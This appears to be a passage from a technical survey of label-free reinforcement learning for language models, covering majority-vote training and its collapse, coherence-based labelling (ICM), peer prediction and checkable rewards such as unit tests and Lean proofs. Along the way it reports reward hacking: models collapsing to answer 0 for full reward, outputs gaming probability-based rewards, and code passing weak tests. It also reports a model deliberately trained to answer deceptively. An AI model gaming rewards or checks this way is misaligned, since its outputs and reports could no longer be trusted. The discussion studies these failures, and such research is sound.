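The effect is easy to calculate if each round of training works perfectly. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the current model, the formula for RLHF gives

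$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ again makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a model answers "7 × 8" with 54 in 60% of cases and 56 in 40%. With $\beta=1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. The probability of 54 rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. This is sharpening, meaning training that concentrates a model on answers it already favoured.

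The main theorem limits how often a model can remain unsure after $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs of answers each. Let $u_T$ be the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own most likely answer a probability of at most $1-\delta$. With high probability,

$$u_T\lesssim\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\,\bigl(1+\sqrt{nc}\bigr)^{-(T-1)/2}\right)$$

where the symbol $\lesssim$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. For $\delta=0.1$, the left side is the share of prompts on which the model is at most 90% sure of its favourite answer. The number $\kappa_0$ measures how unsure the model was at the start. It is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability of the favourite answer, so a model that always gave its favourite a probability of 10% would have $\kappa_0=10$.

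The theorem assumes that the range of possible models includes the ideal result of the training objective, and that $\beta$ is at most about $1/\sqrt n$. It also assumes that the favourite answer has a probability of at least $c$ for every prompt in every round, and that it always leads the runner-up by a fixed margin of $\gamma$ on a logarithmic scale.

The assumption about $c$ is hard to meet for long answers. If a model's favourite answer has 100 tokens, each with 90% probability, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.003%. The term $1/\sqrt{nc}$ is then below 1 only if each round uses more than about 38,000 pairs.

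Fu and colleagues emphasise that the term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially over the rounds, so a poor start matters less and less. They also prove that a single round can fail if the starting model's confidence is too low. But $c$ is the lowest confidence in any round, including the start, so $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$. The shrinking term is therefore never larger than the constant term, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound for given values of $n$, $c$ and $\gamma$.

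Under the theorem, the model that ended up 96% sure of 54 would count as an improvement. Fu and colleagues call the model's most likely answer its "optimal response", so the target is defined by the model's own probabilities. They acknowledge that the early rounds are not meant to fit any external preference. The theorem does not require the most likely answer to be correct, or even to stay the same from one round to the next.

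Greater confidence can still improve accuracy. If a model gives the right answer to a prompt 60% of the time, sharpening will make it give that answer more often, which is also why rewarding a model's most common answer can work. On prompts where the most common answer is wrong, the same training makes the model wrong more often.

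## Rewarding the answer a model gives most often

In Fu and colleagues' theorem, the reward was the log probability of an answer. A simpler way to find the answer a model gives most often is to ask it the same question many times and count its answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training method based on this count, called test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the problems of a test without seeing the correct answers.

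TTRL rewards the answer a model gives most often. This reward is intrinsic, meaning it depends only on the policy's own outputs or confidence. The target is correctness, which is defined independently of the model's answers. But TTRL measures correctness only by a vote among those answers, and each update changes the next vote, so both measurement and training depend on the model.

### Sampling, voting and training

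For each problem, TTRL repeats four steps:

1. The model writes 64 solutions.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and finds the most common one. This counts as the majority answer even if it has less than half the votes.
3. Each solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the majority answer, and 0 otherwise.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the model on 32 of the solutions.

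This method raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a hard maths competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the easier MATH-500. The MATH-500 score was close to that from training on the correct answers to the same problems. The method works less well where the model has less relevant knowledge. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the same model's accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. A smaller model gained 45 percentage points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 17 on the hardest.

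At the start of training on AIME 2024, the model's most common answer was correct for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards matched those the correct answers would have produced. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose the correct answer is 56, and ten solutions give 54 three times, 56 once, and six other numbers once each. The most common answer, 54, is wrong, but the six other numbers still get the correct reward of 0, so six of the ten rewards are right.

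This accuracy can be misleading, although Zuo and colleagues consider it a reliable basis for training. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, 0.3 in this example, so it makes 54 more likely and penalizes the correct answer as much as the six wrong numbers. When the most common answer is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer, no matter how many of the 0s are correctly assigned.

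### What one step does to the odds

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculated where a single vote would take the model if training on it ran to completion. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a match with a known answer.) With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the formula for RLHF multiplies the probability of each solution by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. The reward $r$ is 1 for solutions that reach the majority answer and 0 for the rest. If the solutions that reach it have a total probability of $p$, their new total is

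$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}$$

Dividing by $1-p'$ gives a simpler rule for the odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\beta=1$, each full step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by about 2.72. If that answer starts at a probability of 40%, it rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. The other answers become less likely but keep their proportions to one another.

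Suppose a model's two most common answers to "7 × 8" are 56 and 54, and it gives one of them 40% of the time and the other 30%. The outcome depends on which one starts ahead:

| | Start | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward in either case | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy if 56 starts ahead | 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% |
| Accuracy if 54 starts ahead | 30% | 18% | 8% | 3% |

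The reward rises identically in both cases, so a chart of the reward does not show which one is happening. In real training, each update covers only part of a full step, so the same changes take longer.

### A majority that never changes

He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability approaches 1 geometrically. With full steps and $\beta=1$, each step eventually cuts the remaining gap to about 37% of its previous size. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar, earlier proposition and adds that reward hacking follows if the favoured answer is wrong.

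The theorem assumes that every update covers at least some fixed fraction of a full step and that the majority answer stays the same from the first vote to the last. To test these assumptions, He and colleagues trained on four problems separately, with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answer never changed, and over 50 steps its share rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5%.

The ordinary runs used only eight samples per vote. On one of the four problems, the leading answer made up 6.6% of samples at the start. An answer that rare is missing from 58% of groups of eight, so the early votes would often reward a different answer, and another answer could take the lead by chance.

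Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this sampling noise from the error that arises when the model's most likely answer is wrong. Taking more samples reduces the noise, but when the most likely answer is wrong, it also makes the vote more likely to choose that answer. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time, a majority vote of nine samples is right about 27% of the time, and a vote of 101 samples only about 2%.

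Wang and colleagues' own training method updates the model more cautiously on problems where the vote is split. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. But they point out that a wrong answer can win by a large majority and so look highly reliable, and that there is generally no way to detect this without outside information.

### Early gains, then collapse

To see how long the gains last, He and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model by majority vote on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, the model matched or outperformed one trained on the correct answers on three sets of competition problems. Then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of samples, and nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed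 after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

Other intrinsic rewards failed in different ways. A reward for the total probability of a solution led to very short solutions, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewards for low average uncertainty per token led to repetitive text, because a model can easily predict a phrase it has just repeated.

Training with majority voting can lead a model to give the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model after 846 steps of this training on science problems. Asked how much sucrose a solution needs, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. Asked for the top speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both solutions got the full reward because all the sampled answers were the same.

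*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a similar method, on the expectation that voting helps as long as the majority answer is more accurate than a single sample. Once every sampled answer is 0, the majority answer is the same as each sample, so training has nothing to correct.

He and colleagues also used collapse to compare models. They recorded the training step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards were right. Across seven models, under deliberately harsh settings, this ranged from step 14 to step 195. Models that took longer to collapse gained more from separate training on correct answers. The test requires correct answers to count how many rewards are right, although He and colleagues describe it as needing none.

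### One problem at a time, or thousands

The theorem cannot explain why a model would answer 0 to everything. It treats each problem separately and predicts that the model will settle on the answer it gave most often for that problem at the start. A model that can work out 68.4 grams presumably did not start with 0 as its most common answer.

When He and colleagues trained on one problem at a time, the results matched the theorem much more closely. They ran 25 such experiments, using the average log probability of a solution's tokens as the reward instead of a vote. In 22 of them, the model only became more confident in the answer it first preferred, whether right or wrong. In two of the other three, it switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and in the third it switched from the right answer to a wrong one.

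They then returned to majority voting and varied the number of training problems from 32 to 16,384, with 600 steps in every run. The model collapsed when trained on 512 or more problems, but not on 32 or 128. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 and always did with 512. Their explanation is that a model can fit a few problems through small, local changes, while a large set forces it to change its general behaviour.

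Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more exact mechanism, using a mathematical model of $N$ yes-or-no problems. For problem $i$, let $z_i$ be the log odds that the model answers "yes". Part of $z_i$ is specific to the problem, and part comes from a parameter that all the problems share, such as a general bias towards one answer. On average, training changes $z_i$ at the rate

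$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_j F(z_j)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared parameter, and $F$ is the push that a vote gives towards the leading answer. When each vote uses three samples, $F=p(1-p)(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the probability of "yes".

The first term sharpens the model's answers to each problem separately. It shrinks as $N$ grows, because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second term moves the model towards the same answer on all the problems, and it does not shrink, because the updates from every problem add up in the shared parameter.

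If half the problems lean towards "yes" and half towards "no", the pushes from rewarding each problem's most frequent answer cancel. But a small random tilt towards "yes" strengthens the pushes towards "yes" and weakens those towards "no", so the tilt grows. In the simplest case, where all the problems are equally uncertain, it grows until the leading answers reach a probability of about 79%, and then fades. With more problems, each one takes longer to reach that level, so the tilt has more time to take over.

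In one set of simulations, the tipping point was about 536 problems, close to the size at which He and colleagues saw collapse. But Ding chose the value of $\lambda$, so the match means little. A better test used a small neural network trained by majority vote to predict whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Ding designed one version so that no parameter could push all the answers the same way, and that version never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias, the network did collapse, and more often as the bias grew stronger.

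This is good evidence about the cause, at least in a small network. The theory was less successful at forecasting. In 71% of cases, it correctly predicted from measurements taken before training whether most runs would collapse, and nearly all its mistakes were predictions of too little collapse. Ding also tried a bonus for balancing "yes" and "no" answers across the whole batch. The network stopped giving one answer to everything, but its answers settled into another pattern unrelated to the digits, and its accuracy still fell to chance.

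### Learning from wrong majorities

Since small sets of problems seem safe, He and colleagues tried an extreme case. They picked 32 problems on which the untrained model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After about 100 steps of training, none of the votes matched the correct answers, yet the model's accuracy on two sets of competition problems went up.

A smaller experiment by He and colleagues suggests a reason. They trained the model on six problems, one at a time, for which the solution with the highest reward was mostly wrong. Each time, the model learned to correctly answer two other problems that it had initially got wrong. These were the same two that had gone from wrong to right in the earlier set of 25, where the model's most confident solutions had usually been correct. Becoming more confident in general would therefore help on them, even if the training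 problem taught the model a wrong answer.

That choice of test problems also limits the result. The same general change should do harm on problems where the model's confident solutions are usually wrong. It is still unclear how often the change helps in practice, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the conditions for successful training without labels as unsettled.

### A rephrased question or a slower copy

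Taking the vote from somewhere other than the answers in training can delay collapse. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried two sources in *Co-rewarding*. In the first version, a larger model rephrases each question, and the majority answer to each wording serves as the label for the other. In the second version, the votes come from a copy of the model that changes more slowly. The copy moves about 1% of the way towards the current model at each step early in training, and much less later.

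The table shows the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after training on about 14,000 maths problems:

| Source of the reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.2% | 71.2% | 4.6% |
| Majority vote | 64.1% | 73.4% | 9.2% |
| Rephrased question | 75.9% | 73.8% | 10.6% |
| Slower copy | 91.9% | 77.8% | 14.3% |
| Correct answers | 85.1% | 83.6% | 20.6% |

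On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, training with the slower copy even did better than training on correct answers. But the untrained model solved far fewer of these problems than of the harder ones in MATH-500, probably because it wasn't giving its answers in the expected form. A model can learn that form without correct labels. On the two harder sets, training on correct answers was ahead by about six percentage points.

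Rephrasing kept training stable on one collection of 7,500 problems, but the model still collapsed on the collection of 14,000. Rephrasing can expose an answer that depends on the wording of a question, but it does not protect against a misconception that survives rewording or a model that answers 0 to both versions.

The slower copy kept training stable on both collections. If the model starts answering 0 to everything, it gets no reward for this until the copy does the same. When Zhang and colleagues tried a copy that never changed, the accuracy of its labels stayed nearly flat, while the slowly changing copy's labels became more accurate. However, a copy that follows the model can eventually adopt its errors. Their training curves cover only about 300 steps, and He and colleagues' most stable run with ordinary voting lasted about 1,000, so the slower copy may only postpone the collapse.

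### How much exploration is enough

Another remedy is to add a term to the reward or training objective that keeps the model's answers spread out. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) calls any such term "exploration" and calculates how strong it has to be.

In their simplest case, a model chooses between $n$ answers to one problem. The reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it. An exploration term with coefficient $c$ pulls the model towards giving every answer the same probability. If one answer has probability $M$ and the others share the rest equally, the two forces balance when

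$$c=\frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

The right-hand side is largest at $M=\tfrac12$, where it equals $\frac{n}{4(n-1)}$. With ten answers, this is about 0.278. If $c$ is any higher, no answer can keep a lead, and the model always ends up giving each answer 10% of the time. If $c$ is below $1/n$, or 0.1, an even spread is unstable, and the model is practically certain to collapse onto one answer, which it then gives at least 90% of the time.

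When the coefficient is between 0.1 and 0.278, whether the leading answer takes over depends on where the model starts. If the leading answer begins at 20% and the others are equal, a coefficient above 0.178 is enough to stop it from taking over. If it begins at 40%, the coefficient has to be above 0.267. Exploration is therefore most effective early in training.

The thresholds also depend on the reward. For TTRL's majority reward with 16 samples, Hwang and Hwang calculate 0.363 and 0.766 instead of 0.1 and 0.278. This kind of exploration prevents collapse but leaves accuracy low, since a model that gives ten answers equally often is right only 10% of the time.

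A bonus for rare answers is less drastic. In Hwang and Hwang's version, an answer that appears $N$ times among $G$ samples earns an extra $c\ln(G/N)$. If seven of eight samples agree, those seven each get $1+c\ln(8/7)$ and the eighth gets $c\ln 8$. The eighth earns more if $c\ln 7 > 1$, which requires $c$ to be above 0.514. In tests with a small maths model, a coefficient of 0.45 was too weak to prevent collapse and 0.6 was enough, as the formula predicts.

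### Keeping the right answer available

Exploration of this kind can keep 56 from disappearing when 54 is ahead, but it cannot correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove that if a training rule treats all answers alike, their order from most to least likely never changes. For a less likely answer to overtake a more likely one, the two would first have to become equally likely. The rule would then treat them identically, so they would stay equal.

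The proof covers average training on a single problem. In a network that learns many problems, shared parameters can favour one answer over another. In Hwang and Hwang's experiments, the leading answer to some questions changed after those questions had collapsed, but nothing in this process makes a change to the correct answer more likely.

A test of the rare-answer bonus used 128 problems from MATH-500, chosen so that the model's most frequent answer was wrong for half of them. After 200 steps without the bonus, the model had collapsed onto a single answer on 66% to 79% of the tracked problems. With a bonus coefficient of 0.6, it had done so on at most 2%.

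| | Before training | Vote only | Vote plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single sample is correct | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| At least one of 32 samples is correct | not given | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| The sample picked by a reward model is correct | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept the correct answer among the samples for more problems, but removed most of the improvement in single answers. The extra correct answers are useful only if there is a way to pick them out. Hwang and Hwang used a separate reward model to choose the best of 32 samples. The chosen answers were better with the bonus than without it, but they were best when the samples came from the model before either kind of training. Both kinds of training therefore made the final answers worse for anyone using this reward model to choose them.

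Training can overturn a wrong majority only if its signal favours the correct answer for some reason other than popularity. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check candidate answers, which can correct a popular wrong answer before training reinforces it. He and colleagues likewise saw sustained improvement on arithmetic puzzles, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one.

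## A reward model trained on labels chosen for mutual consistency

Majority voting compares a model's answers to a single question. Another approach that doesn't need correct answers is to check how well a model's labels for many questions fit together. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels in which a pretrained model can predict each label from the others and no two labels contradict each other. (Jiaxin Wen is not the Wen of *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*.) A reward model trained with ICM labels scored higher than one trained on human labels. This result is the strongest case against the view that reward models always need labels from outside.

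### Four claims about two sums

ICM turns every task into claims to label True or False, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". For a set $D$ of claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D)$$

$P_\theta$ is the probability that the pretrained model assigns to a label when its prompt contains all the other labelled claims. $I(D)$ is the number of contradictions, and the weight $\alpha$ is usually 50.

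Take four claims about two sums. The columns show four ways to label them:

| Claim | Correct | Incorrect | Answer is 56 | Answer is 54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 8 = 56 | True | False | True | False |
| 7 × 8 = 54 | False | True | False | True |
| 6 × 9 = 54 | True | False | False | True |
| 6 × 9 = 56 | False | True | True | False |

The logical rule for maths is that two different answers to the same problem cannot both be labeled True. All four labelings obey this rule and each follows a simple pattern, so the score depends on which pattern the model picks up most easily. Suppose the model predicts each label with 90% probability when the labels follow correctness, but only 60% when they follow "the answer is 56" (these numbers are invented). The correctness labeling then scores 50 × 4 × ln 0.9, or about −21, and the other scores about −102.

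Labelling all four claims True breaks the rule for both sums. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so this costs 4 points. But repeated labels are easy to predict, and at 95% each the total is −14, which beats the correct labeling. Wen and colleagues did find that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their search also tries to repair them directly. It starts from about eight random labels and repeats these steps:

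1. Draw a claim, favouring unlabelled ones with a logical link to claims that already have labels.
2. Give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
3. If two labels now contradict each other, try every permitted combination for that pair and choose the one with the best score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score by $\Delta$, keep it with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ falls during the search.

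At a temperature of 10, the search keeps a change that lowers the score by 2 points 82% of the time, and at a temperature of 1 only 14% of the time. The higher temperature lets it move away from poor labelings early on. Step 3 also helps it recover from mistakes. If a random starting label marked "6 × 9 = 56" True and the search then labels "6 × 9 = 54" True, it can change the first label instead of rejecting the second. When Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy on one task dropped only moderately.

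### Comparison with true labels and human labels

The finished labels serve as training data or as examples in a prompt. The main tests used Llama 3.1 models that had only been pretrained. ICM was more accurate than an earlier label-free method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), on all three tasks: 77% against 67% at judging maths solutions (GSM8K), 91% against 63% at recognising true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and 68% against 53% at picking the more helpful and harmless chatbot reply (Alpaca).

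On the first two tasks, ICM did about as well as training on the true labels. On Alpaca, it did better than training on crowdworkers' labels. However, only one person labeled each training pair, while the test used the majority verdict of four, so the crowd labels were a noisy version of the target.

Wen and colleagues also made a set of labels that was as accurate as ICM's but had random errors. Models given these labels did worse than models given ICM's. Random mistakes therefore do more damage than ICM's, perhaps because ICM's fit the model's own understanding of the task.

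In another test, the model had to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time, and ICM was right 80% of the time, the same as with true labels. Human judgments would have been poor labels here. The researchers could tell that ICM was better only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

Wen and colleagues took nearly 400,000 pairs of replies from the data behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. ICM labelled 6,000 pairs, a first reward model trained on those labelled the rest, and the final reward model was trained on the whole set. It scored 75.0% on RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's human labels. They then trained an assistant on each reward model. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of head-to-head comparisons against the one trained with them. The released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which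 had much more training, won 92% against that same opponent.

With 5,000 pairs and a stronger base model, Claude 4 Sonnet, human labels produced the better reward model on average. Most reward models scored close to chance on two hard parts of RewardBench, but the one trained on human labels reached 66%. Wen and colleagues expect this result on tasks where good outside labels contain information the model does not already have.

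### What people still supplied

No person labelled the training pairs for the unsupervised reward model, but people wrote most of the pretrained model's training text, chose the prompts and replies, and described the task as finding the response that is "more helpful, harmless, and honest". They also chose the logical rules, including the rule that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be True. Without this rule, the search on Alpaca almost always gave every claim the same label.

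Measuring success also required outside labels. RewardBench has its own answer key, and the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet evaluated the two assistants, in effect serving as a gold model. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a reward model for images and text that also trains without human labels, but its developers used one labelled benchmark to decide which layer of the network to read, so they did not count that benchmark as evidence that the method transfers to new data.

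For TruthfulQA, the logical rule leaked information about the correct labels. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the rule required two answers to the same question to have the same label exactly when their true labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that does not host its national government. If all the listed answers are false, the rule forces the model to label them all True or all False, so a model that recognizes one as false must label the rest False too. This probably inflated the 91%, though Wen and colleagues found that removing the rule made results on this task only moderately worse.

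Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the published code and settings, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. Without true labels to measure accuracy against, a user would not know when to stop the search.

Much simpler methods came close to ICM's reported results. On Alpaca, a prompt containing one example with a random label did almost as well as one with many true labels. On the maths task, feeding the model's predictions back into its prompt for two rounds was enough. These benchmarks are therefore easy to do well on without labels. With over ten times as many training examples, true labels added about 10 percentage points on GSM8K and Alpaca, while the simple methods gained less, gained nothing or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at that size.

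### Several coherent answers

Wen and colleagues designed one task to be impossible. They generated pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and always counted that poem as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. Mentioning the sun is a consistent standard, but the model does not associate it with good poetry. Searching for coherent labels can find a concept that the model already represents strongly, but the unlabelled poems contain no evidence that somebody wants a different one.

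*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result about CCS, a method that searches a model's internal activity for a pattern that gives confident, opposite verdicts on "yes" and "no" as answers to the same question. A classifier that accepts "yes" whenever the question contains the word "river", and "no" otherwise, always gives such verdicts, but they have nothing to do with the truth. The proof covers arbitrary features, so this kind of consistency cannot pick out knowledge.

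ICM adds mutual predictability, which narrows the choice but can still favour the wrong answer. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) illustrates coherence with sauces. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody puts it on only one. The other 70% are split evenly between four combinations of other sauces. Mayonnaise on both is the most common combination, even though separate votes for each food would select another sauce.

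Qiu and colleagues define coherence as the log probability of the whole combination, which they build up one answer at a time:

$$\chi=\sum_n\log_2P(y_n\mid y_1,\dots,y_{n-1})$$

ICM instead predicts each answer from all the others, so its predictability term can score unusual views highly if they are consistent with one another. If only 2% of people used mayonnaise on both foods, $\chi$ would rank that combination last of the five. But anyone who knew one of the two answers could still predict the other with certainty, so ICM's predictability term would give the combination a perfect score. The search may still avoid such combinations, because the model's first choices, made with few labels in the prompt, tend to follow the common view.

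Qiu and colleagues respond to the objection that a conspiracy theory can also be coherent by saying that the supervision comes from pretraining, which makes labelings that conflict with the training text improbable. They leave open whether this is enough to single out one answer. Their main theorem concerns learning from a mix of labelled and unlabelled examples, and it is only a conjecture that optimising coherence alone has the same effect. If the supervision comes from pretraining, so do its biases, including the preferences for "Freedom" or "Love" that the Oxford team found.

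Sometimes a short description is enough to select the right labeling. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to label survey questions as members of a particular group would answer them. Predictions of Democrats', Republicans' and independents' answers were 81.9% accurate with these labels in the prompt, compared with 81.0% with the groups' real answers. A Democratic and a Republican set of answers can each be coherent, and the party named in the prompt determines which one ICM searches for.

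The labels did not significantly improve predictions for Nigeria or Russia, and they made predictions for Brazil worse. For groups that are poorly represented in the pretraining data, real answers to the questions the model was least certain about helped more than the same number of answers to arbitrary questions.

### Misleading data

A description of the task does not always select the right concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several label-free methods on data with distracting features. ICM took too much compute to run, so they used the method of feeding predictions back into the prompt instead. Adding a character who agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, lowered most methods' accuracy by over 10 percentage points, while changing the tense of a solution usually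 lowered it by less than 2.

Another dataset contained politicians' statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether the statements were accurate, the predictions of nearly every method, including the stand-in for ICM, matched political leaning better than accuracy. On a set of news comments, most methods detected toxicity when the prompt asked about sexual content, but the stand-in for ICM did not.

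Training data with few bad examples caused another problem. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, only one method ranked safe commands above malicious ones more than 75% of the time. That method used labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, which showed the model what "true" meant but had nothing to do with computer security. It reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter model.

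The methods' confidence was also nearly as high for political value judgments as for maths. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, since people would use these methods where they have no true labels to check against.

### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Peer prediction comes from economics, where researchers use it to reward honest reports that nobody can verify. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several models answer the same question, and another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after reading another's. The answer $A_s$ earns

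$$S_s=\sum_t\sum_j\big[\log P_j(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P_j(A_t)\big]$$

where $t$ runs over the answers to predict and $j$ over the experts. If reading $A_s$ raises an expert's estimate for another answer from 10% to 40%, $A_s$ earns $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. If it lowers the estimate to 5%, $A_s$ loses 0.69.

Under the basic theorem, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning no model can expect to gain by lying if all the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives the models higher scores on average. The theorem assumes that the models and experts share the same beliefs about how the models' private answers are related. Qiu and colleagues prove an approximate version for differing beliefs, which needs many participants and experts drawn from the same population. Neither theorem covers collusion. "Honest" here means reporting what one believes, so models that share a misconception can all earn high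 scores for reporting it.

Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it on pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model used for the ranking had only 135 million parameters. Ordinary judging by a 7-billion-parameter model worked less well. However, with a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, honest answers scored higher than deceptive ones when one participant was deceptive, but lower when two or three were.

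The method also suits some subjects better than others. The correlation between peer-prediction scores and accuracy was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. A larger expert can do worse than a smaller one. For individual answers, the correlation with correctness was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and using the one that does best.

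## Rewards from running code and checking proofs

Qiu and colleagues needed a few questions with known answers to choose the expert for peer prediction. For some tasks, a program can check any answer, even to a problem nobody has solved before. For example, finding a formula for an integral can be hard, but a program can test a proposed formula by comparing numbers at a few sampled points. Such a reward is an external check because it is not produced by a learned model. Since a compiler's checks do not become less reliable as the policy improves, He and colleagues expect external rewards to take training further than intrinsic ones.

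### A unit test, a puzzle and a proof

Suppose a policy has to write a program that decides whether a year is a leap year. A unit test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the answer the test's author expects. The author might write three tests, with expected answers of "yes" for 2000, "no" for 2023 and "yes" for 2024. The policy gets a reward of 1 if its program passes all three, and 0 otherwise.

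Suppose a leap-year program is tested on 2000, 2024 and one year not divisible by 4. A program that accepts every year divisible by 4 passes, although 1900 was not a leap year. A program that only lists 2000 and 2024 also passes. The tests check only three inputs, so people have to decide whether those inputs cover the task. They also have to get the expected outputs right, since someone who believes that 1900 was a leap year will write a test that correct programs fail. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes passing unit tests as a proxy for working code.

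In the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, a program can check the whole task once people have chosen the rules. The policy has to combine a few given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, one solution is 3 × 5 + 7. The program checks that the expression uses each number exactly once, contains only the four basic operations, and equals 22. It rejects 3 × 7 + 1, which equals 22 but leaves out the 5 and uses a 1. People could choose different rules. Contestants on the British television show of the same name, for example, don't have to use every number.

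Lean is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. Its proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. A policy can earn a reward for proving that 7 × 8 = 56, but not for any attempt to prove that 7 × 8 = 54, however confident the wording.

An accepted proof shows that the formal statement is true, but that statement may not be what its author meant. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (the whole numbers from zero up) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0 and the statement 3 − 5 + 5 = 5 has a valid proof. An author who meant ordinary subtraction, which gives 3 − 5 + 5 = 3, would have a valid proof of a statement they didn't intend.

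Leaving out a condition can do more damage. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the person translating it into Lean forgets to require primes, the statement becomes trivial, because every number is the sum of itself and zero. Lean would accept this proof, and the policy would get full reward. Lean cannot detect the omission because it has only the faulty version of the conjecture.

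This matters more when nobody writes the formal statements by hand. According to He and colleagues, the theorem prover AlphaProof trained on millions of automatically formalized problems. A faulty translation can still be useful for training, since a proof of the wrong statement can still be valid. But that proof doesn't solve the original problem, and detecting the error requires comparing the formal statement with the original.

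He and colleagues also count some rewards from existing text as external. In one method, a model predicts the next token of a document and earns a reward if the prediction matches. The model cannot change the document, but the reward measures agreement with the document's author. If a web page contains "7 × 8 = 54", the model earns the reward by predicting 54. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, note more generally that rewards from references and environments can still depend on what people put into them.

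### A model that checks its own sums

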